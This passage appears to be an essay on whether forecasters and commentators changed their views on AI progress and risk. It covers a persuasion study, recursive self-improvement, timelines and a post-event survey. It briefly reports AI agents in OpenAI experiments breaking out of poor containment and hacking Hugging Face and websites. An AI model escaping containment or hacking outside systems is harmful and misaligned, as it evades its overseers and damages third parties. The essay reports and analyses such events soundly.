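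The prediction about forecasting has not failed, because AI has only matched people, not outperformed them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be, but for forecasting only "soon to be" could be right. Both sides would expect a tie at this point, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to get stuck near the human level and Alexander expects it to keep improving past that level. The small change from spring to summer might be the start of a plateau, but two seasons are too few to tell. It would also help if Narayanan and Kapoor said how large a lead they would call meaningful.

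De Neufville, a forecaster, has changed his mind about what AI can do. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He also doubted that they could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, until they solved important open problems in mathematics. He now thinks hard-to-explain human judgment matters less than he had supposed, because people often use it as a shortcut when proper analysis would take too long. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, so he isn't neutral, but he says exactly which of his beliefs changed and why.

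### Persuading people against their interests

The evidence on persuasion is worse for Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

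The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This didn't make them significantly more persuasive. But when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness, and their accuracy hardly mattered.

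Changing your opinion of a policy isn't acting against your own interest, so these results don't contradict the prediction as worded. The last experiment comes closer because people gave up money. They talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. But someone who gives 20 pence to a children's charity probably wants to help children, and isn't like a bank clerk who gives a stranger the password. On an ordinary reading of "against their own self-interest", nobody has yet tested the prediction.

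The reason behind the prediction has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor thought people were already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, but in text conversations the best debaters clearly weren't. They could reply that only slow typing held the debaters back. If their remark about teams and simple tools also applies to persuasion, the AI should be compared with several debaters sharing one chat and a stock of prepared paragraphs, which Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test. Such a team might match the AI. The prediction would then hold, but that wouldn't help the bank clerk, who has no team of debaters.

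Most of the AI's effect also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, and in this group the shift had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A skeptic can take some comfort from this if the danger is a slow change in public opinion, but less if an AI needs to persuade someone only once.

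### Narayanan's proviso

Narayanan and Kapoor had also written about what would happen to their framework if AI began to improve itself. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* said its main points were true "even in the face of hypothetical developments such as self-improvement". The guide allowed that parts of the framework might eventually need revising, but said this was too far off for anyone to usefully prepare for.

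Ten months later, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. This was in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. The earlier position was that the framework would still apply under self-improvement, but the keynote allowed that it might not.

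This retreat is smaller than it looks, because the original essay had already made the same concession in a footnote and Narayanan had since signed the joint statement about strong AGI. He also kept much of the old view. He argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and one of the talk's three parts explains why he isn't very worried about recursive self-improvement. He seems to have moved a doubt from a footnote to the first line of his argument, without saying how large it is.

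People don't usually attach provisos to hinges. The historian mentioned at the beginning would not add "unless and until something turns up" to the claim that the earth existed a hundred years ago. By naming an exception, Narayanan treats the framework as an ordinary belief, or at least as one he could give up.

The weak point of the proviso is the word "discontinuity". *AI 2027* predicts that progress will become extremely steep without any sudden break, so the future it warns about could arrive without triggering the proviso. Narayanan describes a discontinuity that makes AI's future impacts look very different from its past ones, but we would recognize it only after those impacts had begun. A numerical threshold would be more useful, such as AI improving as much in one year as it had in the previous six.

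### Patel changes his mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a well-known podcast, now expects powerful AI sooner than he used to. On the Limitless Podcast, he had put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040 at 60 percent. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

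Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful new questions or find new fields of inquiry. Patel agrees, but points out that AI solved the problem without being able to do either. It combined ideas from neighboring fields and was extraordinarily persistent.

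He thinks this kind of ability matters even more in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so proofs are only part of what they want. AI companies mostly want methods that measurably improve their models, and don't much care why they work. Patel also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, and company figures on how much researchers now use AI. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

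One critic objected that somebody still has to define what counts as better, and that this is most of the work, since AI can raise a badly chosen score without improving. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures exist. Researchers can check how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. These measures are harder to game than most tests, but measuring how quickly a model learns doesn't show researchers how to make it learn faster.

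Patel changed only part of his view. For a year and a half he had argued that AI is much less useful than it looks because it can't learn on the job as people do, and he still thinks so. He says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't edit his videos. But he no longer assumes that this weakness will hold back AI research too. If AI can do the research anyway, it can help remove the weakness.

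Patel seems to have changed his mind about a crux rather than a hinge. He can name the belief he gave up, he gave it up within about three months, and most of his other beliefs stayed the same. On Pritchard's account, people usually lose a hinge slowly, as many of the beliefs around it change. But Patel's forecast is about capability and timing, and someone could accept all of it and still expect people to stay in control.

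### Erdil and Newport

Two weeks later, Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects AI progress to take longer. Patel (2026) says in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he had planned a debate but found that they agreed on far more than he expected. They differ mainly over a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computer chips and data, so that years of progress happen in months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in this and gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

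Erdil may have moved too. Patel's 2025 podcast with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which would mean about 2055. A title is only a rough guide to a forecast, and full automation may not be the same as AGI, so the 15-year difference is weak evidence of a change. Still, Erdil, who is known for long timelines, now sees up to a one-in-five chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029.

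Suppose a catastrophe in the next few years could come only from an explosion of this kind, and that Kokotajlo and Erdil thought such an explosion equally likely to end badly. If Kokotajlo gives the explosion a 50 percent chance and Erdil gives it 10 to 20 percent, Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk would be 2.5 to 5 times Erdil's. Disagreements about timing like this one are much too small to explain the factor of 167 between the two groups' medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. Erdil and Kokotajlo's other important crux was how well powerful AI systems would treat people, and whether the mostly nice behavior today's systems seem to show is evidence of that.

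The computer scientist and author Cal Newport has not changed his mind. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, September 2026) argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. Newport thinks it would take many key innovations beyond larger language models. AI companies reply that their models will find these innovations themselves, which he calls an old futurist idea that lets people avoid the technical details.

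Part of Newport's view is an ordinary causal claim that evidence could test. If language models became as good at AI research as the best people, he would be wrong about how far they can go. But he doesn't name any finding in his post that would show he was wrong. His complaint that the idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to the 1960s is no argument against it, since people described space travel long before anyone managed it. METR's estimate came out two months after his post and supplied some of the technical detail he found missing, so we can't tell from the post how he would respond to it.

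Newport also worries about AI. He thinks OpenAI's experiments, in which agents hacked Hugging Face, were reckless. In his view, the company took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released it with poor containment because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test. He expects more such harm and wants somebody to intervene, but he doesn't expect extinction. Aaronson counts agents breaking out and hacking websites among the warning signs that skeptics once asked for. Newport and Aaronson could agree about everything that happened that summer and still disagree about whether to blame the agents' behavior or the people running the test. If agents kept breaking out at companies that took proper precautions, Newport's explanation would be harder to defend.

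### What the tournament's first results showed

In July, Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI down, with checks on data center activity. People in his movement are putting a lot of money and energy into getting such a treaty. The forecasters put the chances at 1 percent and 2.2 percent. He didn't accept the answer, and wrote with some embarrassment, "I still reject them the first time they really challenge my worldview".

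His reason was that AI experts had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters had. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* supports this. Of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament, the institute checked the 38 that had resolved. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
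|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio between the two groups' expectations about AI progress. The four results aren't independent, since anyone who underestimated AI in general would get all four wrong, so we can't multiply the ratios to favor the experts by about 65 to 1. Treated as a single finding, the results favor the experts by perhaps 3 to 1, though the experts were also surprised, to a lesser degree.

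This doesn't show that the experts are right about catastrophe. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example, and the experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost less than half of what it did. The institute also found that the most accurate forecasters didn't consistently rate existential risk higher or lower than the least accurate did. The accuracy scores cover bioweapons and carbon capture as well as AI, so they might hide a link between being right about AI and fearing it, but four AI results would be weak evidence for one.

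An earlier analysis of the same tournament seemed to favor the skeptics. Participants had also predicted one another's estimates, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that those who predicted best gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from all causes. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put it at 0.4 percent and the worst fifth at 7 percent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. The paper suggests that people who understand their opponents' arguments best end up less worried. That may be so, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do. If most participants gave low estimates, anyone with a low estimate would predict the others well without understanding their arguments.

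Superforecasters underestimated AI in 2022, but they no longer expect less of it than everybody else. In February 2026 the institute published a wave of its recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, that asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

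Many of the superforecasters added that an AI win wouldn't mean much, because the benchmark has many questions about weather, sports and finance and keeps testing new AI systems, one of which would eventually win by luck. Aaronson might see this as moving the test again, but they said it before the result came in, as people should if they think a finding has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Anyone who found these faults only in July would be harder to believe.

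### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

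Eighty-nine people answered both before and after. Their median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, although most people didn't change their answer. Twenty-nine raised it and six lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their answer and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their answer and eight kept it the same.

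Newcomers probably moved more because the arguments were new to them. That fits Field's suggestion that some people are unworried because they don't know the safety literature, except that these newcomers started out about as worried as everyone else. Hearing an argument again should change nothing for someone who has already taken it into account, so the experts' lack of movement isn't a sign of a closed mind. Two people moved down, which is too few to show that experts find the case weaker on closer inspection.

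The audience chose to attend, so it doesn't represent the public, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after hearing the case for them. They also asked for the second answer the same evening. Given what Hackenburg and colleagues found when they followed up with people months later, we should expect a good part of the change to have worn off by the following winter.

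### Moving with other people

Social pressure also exists outside lecture halls. Patel spent three months debating people about superintelligence, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his essay. Talking to people who know more is a good way to learn, but Patel's views and the *AI 2027* team's are therefore not independent evidence.

Changes of mind with a common source should count as one piece of evidence, just as several news stories about one laboratory test would. If one well-informed skeptic changes their mind and four others follow, the four add little evidence, though five changes in the same month may look more impressive. Likewise, five skeptics who keep their view while reassuring each other provide hardly more evidence than one.

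We also hear about a biased sample of people, because a podcaster who suddenly expects superintelligence by 2030 gets more coverage than thousands of researchers who thought about it and didn't change their minds. Someone can also keep the same view without ignoring the evidence. Kokotajlo had expected very fast progress, so a year of it gave him little reason to change his view.

A change of mind can show that a belief wasn't a hinge for that person. De Neufville's belief that AI couldn't compete with the best forecasters wasn't a hinge, and neither was Patel's belief that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Both beliefs are about capability or timing. We have much less evidence about beliefs concerning catastrophe itself. It comes from the few concerned participants in 2023 who became less worried when governments began to pay attention, and from an audience at Harvard on one evening.

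A recurring panel could supply more evidence. It would need to ask the same people every year, in separate questions, what AI will be able to do, when, and how likely a catastrophe is if AI gains those abilities. The panelists would write down their reasons before seeing anyone else's. If their predicted dates kept changing through several years of surprises but their estimates of the risk from AI with those abilities did not, we would know to look for what kept those estimates fixed.
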